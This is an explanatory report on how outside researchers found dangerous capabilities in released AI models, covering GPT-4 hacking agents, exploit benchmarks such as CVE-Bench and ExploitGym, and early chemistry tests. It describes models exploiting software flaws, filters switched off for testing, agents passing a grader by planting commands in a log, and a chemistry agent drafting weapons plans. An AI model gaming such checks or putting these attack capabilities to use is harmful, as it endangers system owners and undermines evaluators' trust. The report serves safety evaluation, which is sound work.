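# Dangerous capabilities of deployed AI models found by outside researchers, 2023–2025

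## What it means to find a dangerous capability after release

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then writes text in response to what a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek build these models and release them to the public, usually after testing them for harmful uses. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers outside these companies ran their own tests on released models and published evidence that some could exploit software flaws, answer specialist questions about viruses, shift political opinions or help with fraud. The tests measured different things, and how a developer or government should respond to the evidence depends largely on what each test measured.

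A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can already use through an app, through a programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model) or by downloading it. An outside researcher is anyone who tests the model without working for its developer. This includes people at universities, nonprofits, security firms, government institutes and rival AI companies. Findings from rivals call for some extra caution because they sell competing products. A dangerous capability is something the model can do that could contribute to serious harm if someone misused it, whether or not anyone has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Much of this is dual-use. For example, the same advice on fixing a failed virus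 culture could help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to cause harm.

Here, to "find" a capability means to publish evidence of it, though the developer may already have known about it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies keep much of what they learn from internal evaluations private. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a developer missed a capability or saw it and judged the release acceptable.

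### Ability, willingness and uplift

Ability is the most straightforward thing to measure. Testers give the model a task with a checkable result, such as finding a hidden string of text on a practice server, and count how often it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Changing those conditions can change the score substantially.

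Testers measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests by its refusal rate, the share of those requests it declines. Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse such requests and, often, adding filters that block dangerous answers. A low refusal rate shows that the safeguards are weak, but not that the answers are any good. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, cautions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model that complies in its attack tests may still give information that is wrong or that a novice could not use. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that refuses every question scores zero on a test of ability even if it knows the answers.

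A model's refusals also do not reliably predict how it will behave during a longer task. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a set of experiments with simulated crimes, two of Anthropic's Claude models carried out individual steps about equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do harm. Both refused at high rates when questioned forcefully afterwards.

Uplift concerns people. It is how much better they do at a task with the model than with their other resources, such as a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for making it a core safety measurement. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people who have the model. Their uplift ratio is

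U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. The trials of the model alone help show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on its answer. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as calling for the highest level of scrutiny.

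The uplift ratio, U, should be reported with the baseline success rate, because a rise from 1 to 5 successes in 100 gives the same U as a rise from 20 to 100. In a trial with a dozen novices, an infinite ratio may mean only that the trial was too small to catch a rare success without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

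In an invented example, testers send a chatbot called Alder 100 requests for help opening a certain make of safe without the code, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Alder declines only 3. A locksmith reads the other 97 answers and finds 5 that would work. Then 200 volunteers try to open the safe. Of the 100 who have only a search engine, 30 succeed. Of the 100 who also have Alder, 27 succeed, and some lose time on bad advice. U is therefore 27/30, or 0.9. Alder failed the test of its safeguards, but access to it did not raise the volunteers' success rate.

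Uplift may be closest to what people worry about, but it is hard to measure. Trials with human subjects can take months, during which newer models appear, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Researchers instead use safer proxy tasks, but it is uncertain how well these reflect the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the existing uplift studies, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Persuasion experiments differ because the participants are the model's targets. A change in their opinions measures the model's ability to persuade, while measuring uplift would require a comparison with what a campaigner could achieve without the model.

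### Why capabilities surface late

Testers have to discover what a finished model can do by using prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. Developers do this before release, with limited staff and a launch date to meet. After release, anyone with an account can try, and some of those people know things about virology or network security that the developer's testers do not.

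Tools make the most visible difference to what a model can do. By itself a language model only produces text. Surrounding software, called a scaffold, can let it run commands, browse the web, read the results and choose a next step. A model connected in this way is called a large language model (LLM) agent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) reviewed improvements of this kind, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of selecting the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the extra training computation needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically cost less than 1 per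 cent as much as the original training. These were estimates based on other people's results, not on new experiments.

Later work tested this on hacking tasks. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, improved an agent's score on a set of practice break-ins by more than 40 per cent over its starting score, using eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip or the equivalent. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools around one leading model and raised its score on the institute's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The refined setup could also match the older one's performance while processing about 13 per cent as much text. The institute warns that it may still be underestimating what models can do, since it often lacks access to fine-tuning and does not use as much computation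 as it could.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts "pass at 5", and it can look far more alarming than a single-attempt score. Whether it is the fair measure depends on the task. An intruder knows at once when a break-in has worked and can ignore the failed attempts, but a novice in a laboratory who gets five contradictory answers may have no way to tell which is right.

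Expert questions reveal knowledge that general tests miss. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests can inflate scores by rewarding shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute instead wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, and gave them both to models and to people with doctorates or similar experience. The experts scored roughly 40 to 50 per cent, which provides the baseline needed to interpret a model's score.

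A positive finding is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. One well-documented success shows that a model has the capability, at least under the tester's conditions, whereas a failure may show only that the tester did not try hard enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that a measured rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling together. If a procedure brings out a capability on 10 per cent of attempts when the model has it, twenty independent attempts would miss it about 12 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, they would miss it about 82 per cent of the time, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability. Testers can estimate a procedure's success rate by first trying it on a model known to have the capability. They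 also need to know how often it produces false positives, since a grader who counts every fluent answer as a success will report capabilities the model lacks.

Outside researchers have often failed to report such conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the academic literature from 2022 to early 2026 and found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best then available. Only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through intermediate steps before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. The audit covered applied fields such as medicine, law and education, so it does not show how common these problems are in tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, it is a good reason to treat every 2023 finding that a model could not do something as applying only to the setup and date of the test.

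### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer's options after a finding depend heavily on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can add a filter, retrain the model, suspend an account or withdraw the product, and the change reaches every user. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download and run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025.

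A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined people can still get copies stored elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and it can no longer see how the model is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the advisory group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, add that developers can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. They also note that the danger is limited because the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk from them comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

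The importance of each kind of test result depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. If a hosted model has a low refusal rate, the developer can work on raising it. Even a high refusal rate gives little protection in an open-weight model, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards, so results on ability and uplift matter most there. Some models, including R1, are available both ways, and test results from the company's app may differ from those for the downloaded copy.

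Open-weight models are the hardest for developers to repair after release, but they are also the ones outsiders can examine most thoroughly. A saved copy of the weights stays the same, so other researchers can repeat a test on it, whereas a hosted model can change after a test and make it impossible to repeat. Tse and colleagues count independent scrutiny and reproducible research among the main benefits of open release.

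### Incident or hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has supplied the most widely applicable vocabulary for deciding whether a finding counts as something having gone wrong. Under the definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, prepared for it, an AI incident is an event or circumstance, or a series of them, in which the building, use or failure of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of these kinds:

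- injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A serious AI hazard is one where the plausible harm includes death or serious injury.

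A laboratory finding that harms no one, such as a chatbot answering a virology question in a test or an agent breaking into a researcher's own practice server, is therefore not an incident. It can be a hazard, a category in which Perset and Aranda include near misses and AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. They add that hazards are "not simply AI models in general" but also elements of a system's design, training and operating context. On that reading, the strongest candidate is a dangerous ability demonstrated in a model that people can already use, with safeguards that do little to stop them from using that ability. A low refusal rate alone is a weaker candidate, because Alder's bad advice about safes could hardly lead to a burglary that would not have happened anyway.

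The definitions depend heavily on the word "plausibly" but set no threshold for it. They also leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address. An experiment on people who never agreed to take part could itself be an incident if it breaches their rights.

### The cases by date

Dates are those on which the testers' work first became public, which for some studies came well before journal publication.

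| Date | Who tested | Models | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University | GPT-4 | Chemistry |
| June 2023 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Several public chatbots | Biology |
| October 2023 | ETH Zurich | GPT-4 and others | Inferring personal details |
| January 2024 | RAND, a US research organisation | Two unnamed models | Biology |
| March 2024 | EPFL, a Swiss university, and colleagues | GPT-4 | Persuasion |
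| April 2024 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | GPT-4 and others | Known software flaws |
| October 2024 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | GPT-4o | Phone scams |
| Late 2024 | Harvard University and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phishing emails |
| January–February 2025 | Cisco with the University of Pennsylvania; Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful requests, biological weapons |
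| April 2025 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and colleagues | OpenAI's o3 and others | Virology |
| April 2025 | University of Zurich | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 | Persuasion on Reddit |
| July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and colleagues | Hosted and open-weight models | Political persuasion |
| September 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US government | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Cybersecurity, safeguards |

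## GPT-4 agents that exploited known software flaws

Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three studies of hacking by LLM agents in the first half of 2024. All three focused on GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling through its API. In February the agents attacked practice websites. In April they attacked copies of real software with published flaws, and in June teams of agents attacked similar software without being given a description of its flaws.

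Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these mistakes let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading private records or logging in as an administrator. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. After someone reports a vulnerability, the software's maker usually releases a correction, called a patch. The flaw then often gets a numbered entry and a short description in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Many owners do not install the patch right away. Until they do, their systems have a one-day vulnerability, meaning a publicly known flaw that hasn't been fixed on those systems. The public description often doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw, so an attacker still has to work that out.

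### Practice websites, February 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built working websites with 15 known types of flaw and kept them in a sandbox, a closed environment where an attack cannot reach anyone else. They gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, a tool for running code and six public documents about web security. They told the agent to hack the site but did not name the flaw. It had five attempts at each flaw, with up to ten minutes per attempt, and succeeded if it reached a preset goal, such as obtaining private user information.

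GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once, including all four that the researchers rated easy, five of the six rated medium and two of the five rated hard. The older GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open-weight models exploited none. When the researchers removed the documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73 to 13 per cent, which means that much of its success depended on them.

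GPT-4 succeeded in 42.7 per cent of individual attempts. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, GPT-4 would have exploited about 94 per cent of the flaws at least once in five attempts. The actual figure was 73 per cent because the successes were spread unevenly across the flaws. The agent exploited two flaws on every attempt and never exploited four others. Extra attempts help only with flaws that a model can sometimes exploit.

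Fang and colleagues also ran the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information, and the researchers could not find the site's owner to report it. They called their results the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that they found no concrete harm from this flaw. Under the OECD's definitions, the finding would be a hazard at most. They told OpenAI about the work before publishing it, and noted that OpenAI's API did not block the agents.

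The security researcher Chris Rohlf criticized the study in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He pointed out that ordinary tools had long automated attacks on the same kinds of flaw, and that the study included no comparison with them. The researchers had released neither the practice sites nor the prompts, so no one else could judge how difficult the sites were. Rohlf also considered one flaw in 50 deliberately chosen old sites a poor result.

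### Fifteen published flaws, April 2024

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) used 15 flaws in software that people run outside the laboratory. Fourteen had CVE entries, and the other came from a 2017 academic paper on online shops and their databases. Thieves had used a form of that flaw to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the 15 were in websites or web software, but the set also included flaws in a Python package and in a program for managing containers (the isolated compartments in which many servers run their software). Eight were rated high or critical in severity.

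The researchers left out closed-source software because its makers typically disclose a flaw only after patching it, which leaves outsiders no vulnerable copy to test. They also dropped any flaw they could not reproduce, for instance because the published description was too vague. The remaining 15 are flaws that a small academic group could reproduce, so they may well be easier to attack than average.

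The agent was simple, with 91 lines of code and no separate planning component. The model chose an action, received the result and chose the next action. It could browse the web, retrieve search results, run commands, edit files and run code, and it had the CVE description of the flaw. In a prompt of roughly a page and a half, the researchers encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. They ran all the attacks against sandboxed copies of the vulnerable software and checked by hand whether each one had worked.

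The researchers tested ten models in this setup: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and models from the French company Mistral. None came from Anthropic or Google. The last column of the table below shows 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Setup | Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
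| GPT-4 with the description | 13 of 15 | 86.7% | 62–96% |
| The same, only flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52–95% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 1 of 15 | 7% | 1–30% |
| Each of the nine other models, with the description | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–20% |

GPT-4 failed to exploit two flaws, both newer than its training data. In one case, the agent could not navigate the website's menus. In the other, the detailed description was in Chinese, which Fang and colleagues thought might have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

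Because the test covered only 15 flaws, GPT-4's 87 per cent success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and the way the researchers chose the flaws adds further uncertainty. The evidence that the description helped is much stronger, because the plausible ranges for its success rate with and without the description do not come close to overlapping. The other models exploited none of the flaws, but each could have a true success rate of up to 20 per cent. Fang and colleagues cautiously suggested that GPT-4 might have an "emergent capability", one that appears suddenly as models grow. A more ordinary explanation is that the weaker models could not operate the tools. In the February study, a small open-weight model called OpenChat 3.5 tried the right type of attack in about a quarter of its attempts but never completed one. This suggests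 that some open-weight models already had the relevant knowledge and could catch up by getting better at using tools.

GPT-4 succeeded on 40 per cent of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), close to the 87 per cent observed. Counting a success when any of five attempts works (pass at 5) seems fair here, because a few failed attempts would hardly stand out. Rohlf himself had noted in February that public websites often receive tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes.

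Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was already 2.8 times cheaper than a human expert. An average attempt cost $3.52 in OpenAI fees, so at a 40 per cent success rate each success cost $8.80, compared with $25 for an expert who earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour per flaw. But the $8.80 counts repeat successes against the same flaw separately. The 75 attempts, five at each of 15 flaws, cost about $264 and exploited 13 flaws, or about $20 per exploited flaw. An attacker who stopped at the first success would pay less. The researchers acknowledge that the expert's half-hour is a guess, and neither the agent's cost nor the expert's includes finding a vulnerable target or checking whether the attack worked.

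### Was the agent copying published attacks?

*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), a second critique, appeared on 21 April. Its main objection concerned the agent's web search tool. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to them, and that link was often the first search result. An agent with web search could therefore have looked up a finished attack and adapted it to the target, which is useful automation but much less than working out an attack from a description.

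The results for flaws published after the training data ended make it unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting attacks from its training, but the agent could still have found them through web search. The fall to 7 per cent without the description does not show whether GPT-4 found the attacks online or worked them out itself. Success would fall in either case, because an agent that does not know which flaw it is looking for cannot look up an attack. Keeping the description and switching off the search would help distinguish the two explanations, but Fang and colleagues did not report such an experiment. Rohlf tried it by hand on one flaw, and GPT-4 failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain. This is weak evidence on its own, because the test covered only one flaw and did not use the agent's tools or prompt.

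Copying public exploits cannot easily explain the whole result, though it could explain most of it. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which he had found none. Without the description, the agent still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The description, or the search it made possible, may therefore have supplied much more than the location of the flaw. This evidence is weak, however, because identification counted if it happened in any of the five attempts at a flaw. If the agent identified each of the five flaws in only one attempt, a 40 per cent success rate would have given about two exploits.

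Rohlf also thought that the flaws were too easy to exploit. Their severity ratings describe how serious each flaw is and are a poor guide to how much skill an attack takes. The length of the attacks is also weak evidence of difficulty. The agent's average number of actions ranged from 11 to 49 depending on the flaw, and one success took 100, but 70 of those were spent navigating a complicated website. An easy exploit can still do a lot of damage to an unpatched system, but Rohlf's point was about what the model adds. He warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". The study had no human participants, so it could not measure uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it.

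The April study did respond to Rohlf's February complaint about existing tools. Fang and colleagues ran two widely used open-source programs, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither found or exploited any of the flaws. This baseline is weaker than it looks, because the programs could not be run on several of the flaws and the researchers described these tools as unable to exploit flaws autonomously. A fairer comparison would be with a competent person who had the same tools and the links that Rohlf found.

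The remaining objection was that nobody could check the work, because the researchers had not released the agent's code, its prompt, or the model's outputs. This was partly because of OpenAI. Fang and colleagues report in the paper's ethics statement that they told the company about their findings before publication and that it "explicitly requested" that they not release their prompts to the broader public. They agreed to supply the prompts only on request. Rohlf argued that publication would have put nobody at risk, since bad actors should be assumed to have similar tools already, and that secrecy mainly deprives defenders of information.

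Tests from around the same time by Mary Phuong and colleagues had found considerably weaker hacking ability, and Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt largely explained the difference. If they were right, the prompt OpenAI wanted withheld was also what other researchers most needed to reproduce the result. There is a reasonable case for withholding a prompt that could be used for attacks, but giving it to independent testers would have made the finding easier to trust.

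### Teams of agents, June 2024

The group's third study, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), supplied part of the missing control by withholding the descriptions and making sure that the agents did not look the flaws up. It also changed the agent. In April, a single agent without a description had tended to pick one type of attack and stay with it even when it was not working. In the new system, a planning agent explored the website and decided what to try, and a manager passed the work to six other agents, most of which specialised in one type of attack. The manager could use what one agent had learned when sending out the next.

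The study's title uses "zero-day" in a broader sense than is standard. *AutoPentest* (2025), a later paper on automated security testing, points out that security specialists usually reserve the term for flaws that are not publicly known. The flaws in this study all had public CVE entries, but they were new to the model, whose training data ended in December 2023, and the agents had no description of them. Finding such a flaw is harder than exploiting one with a description, but the study did not show agents discovering flaws that no human had found.

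The team exploited 8 of the 15 flaws (53 per cent) within five attempts. Its success rate was 2.7 times that of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws, which exploited about 3. A single agent that had the descriptions succeeded about 1.4 times as often as the team. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none. Removing either the specialist agents or the background documents cut the team's success rate on single attempts to a quarter of what it had been.

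A flaw in alf.io, an open-source ticket reservation system, appears in both the April and June studies and shows how much a description of the flaw can help. The single agent in April had the description and exploited the flaw. The team of agents in June failed without it, because nothing on the website pointed to the part of the system where the flaw lay. The two studies also share three other flaws, so their totals are not fully independent.

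The June result partly answers Rohlf's main objection. GPT-4 agents could successfully attack real software without looking up a published exploit for it. However, they did so only for websites, and 8 of the paper's 14 listed flaws were of medium severity. It is also unclear what the documents covered. Fang and colleagues write that they gathered material relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", which probably means the type of attack but could be read more broadly.

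The paper also has some inconsistent figures. It refers to 15 flaws, but its tables list 14. It gives the success rate on single attempts as 33.3 per cent in the results and 18 per cent in the section on costs. At $4.39 an attempt, the lower rate gives about $24 per success, the figure Fang and colleagues use, and the higher rate gives about $13. Both are below their estimate of $75 for a human expert, which again rests on an assumed working time. The 53 per cent figure is consistent with a total of 15 flaws, so the main result is probably sound, but the cost estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

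### A larger and harder set of web flaws

After the three hacking papers and some work on phone-scam agents, the Illinois group built a public test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). It uses 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical and published in a six-week period in May and June 2024. The group reproduced a working exploit for each flaw, so an agent's failure could not mean that the flaw was impossible to exploit. An automatic grader checked whether the agent had caused any of eight kinds of damage, such as changing a database or making the site stop responding. The group released the data and code, so Rohlf's complaint about secrecy does not apply to this later work.

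The scores were much lower than in April 2024, although the model was newer. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agents exploited up to 13 per cent of the flaws without a description and 25 per cent with one, in five attempts. (These figures follow the paper's results section; its introduction gives 13 per cent as the figure with a description.) Too much changed between the studies for the drop from 87 to 25 per cent to show how much the earlier agent had relied on public exploits, but it does show that the April figure should not be applied to serious web flaws in general.

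Two findings from CVE-Bench also support Rohlf's view that language models were mostly combining existing tools. The group gave its team of agents a standard database-testing program, which it had left out in June 2024 for technical reasons. Database access, the kind of attack that program automates, then made up 68 per cent of the team's successes when the agents had no description of the flaw and 30 per cent when they had one. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without a description than with one because it looked for other flaws that were easier to exploit than the intended one.

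The researchers took between 5 and 24 hours to reproduce a single flaw, including setting up the vulnerable software. At the $50 an hour that the group used in 2024, that is $250 to $1,200 per flaw, compared with the April paper's estimate of $25 for half an hour's work. An attack would cost less, because an attacker would not normally have to set up the target, but half an hour now looks optimistic for a human. The agents may therefore have had a larger cost advantage than the April paper claimed on the flaws they could exploit.

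The automatic grader had faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit that Zhu and Kang helped write, found that for one type of attack the grader checked only whether a certain command appeared in a log, not whether it had run. Agents could pass by inserting the command anywhere, which overstated performance by 32.5 per cent. The group corrected this fault and one other. Checking by hand, as in the 2024 studies, was slower but less prone to this kind of error.

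Models then improved very quickly on the same test. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions, lists a score of 90 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 tasks and gives the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, which corresponds to the harder of the two settings. The best agents of early 2025 had scored 13 per cent in that setting. The comparison is not exact, because the tasks and the agents' tools differ, but those differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

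### Exploitation ability in 2026

By 2026, tests using web flaws had become too easy to distinguish the best models, and researchers moved on to software that is much harder to attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. University researchers designed the test, but staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the paper, gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments, so this was not a purely outside evaluation.

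Each agent received a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw typically just makes a program crash or misbehave. The agent had to turn that into control over the target, and prove it by retrieving a secret that was otherwise out of reach. A second AI agent then judged the attempt from its record, and rejected it if the first had used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. This rule addresses the doubt Rohlf had raised about the 2024 result. The judging looks reliable. Two of the researchers also assessed 58 attempts, and one AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. The results for two of the Claude models, including the best one, relied only on the slightly less accurate judge.

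The agents had one attempt of up to two hours to exploit each flaw. In the main experiment the researchers turned off some standard defences on the target software, and they ran the models under special access programmes that removed the developers' filters. They then turned the defences back on and repeated the successful cases.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Still working, defences on |
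|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 is 17 per cent of the full set, but this understates its ability because many of the flaws cannot lead to full control of the target. The researchers who built the benchmark privately estimated that 60 to 70 per cent can, which would raise the model's score to about 27 per cent of the achievable total. It was also still finding new exploits when they extended the time limit to six hours. The right-hand column better indicates the threat to a well-configured system. Ordinary defences stopped most of the attacks, including every attack by the four weakest models, but not all of those by the strongest three.

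Agents also often succeeded by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were given. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of the 210 cases where it took control of the target, and those 90 did not count towards its score. Finding flaws had been the GPT-4 agent's main weakness in 2024, but two years later the leading models came across unlisted flaws while trying to exploit others.

Anthropic has run an experiment similar to the April 2024 one on its own model, Mythos Preview. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack systems that have not installed it. This used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws without human help. Anthropic sells the model it tested, but the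 result is consistent with outsiders' measurements, and browsers are far harder to attack than most of the software in the Illinois studies.

The research group Epoch AI provides the most useful overview, combining about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in developing exploits, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes Mythos Preview as a step up, most clearly in simulated attacks that require many sequential steps.

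Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find new flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, while Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the earlier tools were already very good.

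OpenAI's models continued to improve over the summer. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that a specialised version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released only to verified defenders, scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, while the ordinary version scored 25.95 per cent. The ordinary version's score is nearly double the 13 per cent that Wang and colleagues had measured for it about a month earlier, presumably because OpenAI used a different setup. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified all three models in a new general-purpose family, including the cheapest, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", the highest in the company's risk framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff used a specialised model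 from this family to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome, which Google has since fixed.

Attacks on up-to-date, widely used products remained difficult at that point. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new general-purpose models, on such products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates, though in every success the model compromised a current system under controlled conditions. GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of the flaws involved.

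Developers' safeguards had also changed. In February 2024, OpenAI's programming interface had not blocked the Illinois agents. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, in 88 per cent of cases before the agent had used any tools. The researchers used only their ordinary prompt, so they did not measure how well the filters would resist deliberate attempts to get around them.

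## Chemistry and biology tests of chatbots, 2023–2024

The first outside reports of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in chatbots appeared in the spring and summer of 2023, when there was no agreed way to test for it. A hacking test can check whether the agent gets into a practice server, but researchers could not test a chatbot's weapons advice by following it. Instead, they counted refusals, ran exercises with volunteers and asked experts to grade written plans. The early studies showed that models would discuss such subjects. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI took up the separate question of whether this gave anyone an advantage over a search engine. All of these results are for models from 2023. Later models scored far higher, and on one test they outscored expert virologists.

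### GPT-4 as a chemist, April 2023

Less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent that could plan and run chemistry experiments. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, connected OpenAI's models to web search, equipment manuals, a tool for running code and a liquid-handling robot. In the hardest test, the agent had to carry out two standard organic chemistry reactions. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients and wrote instructions for the robot. When it got the name of one piece of equipment wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. The robot then ran the instructions, and chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

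The researchers also gave the agent 11 requests to make illegal drugs or chemical weapons. It offered a plan for four and refused seven. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The agent refused two of the seven immediately because it recognised the names, and the other five only after searching the web for information about the substance. Boiko and colleagues therefore expected it to be less reliable at refusing requests for unfamiliar compounds.

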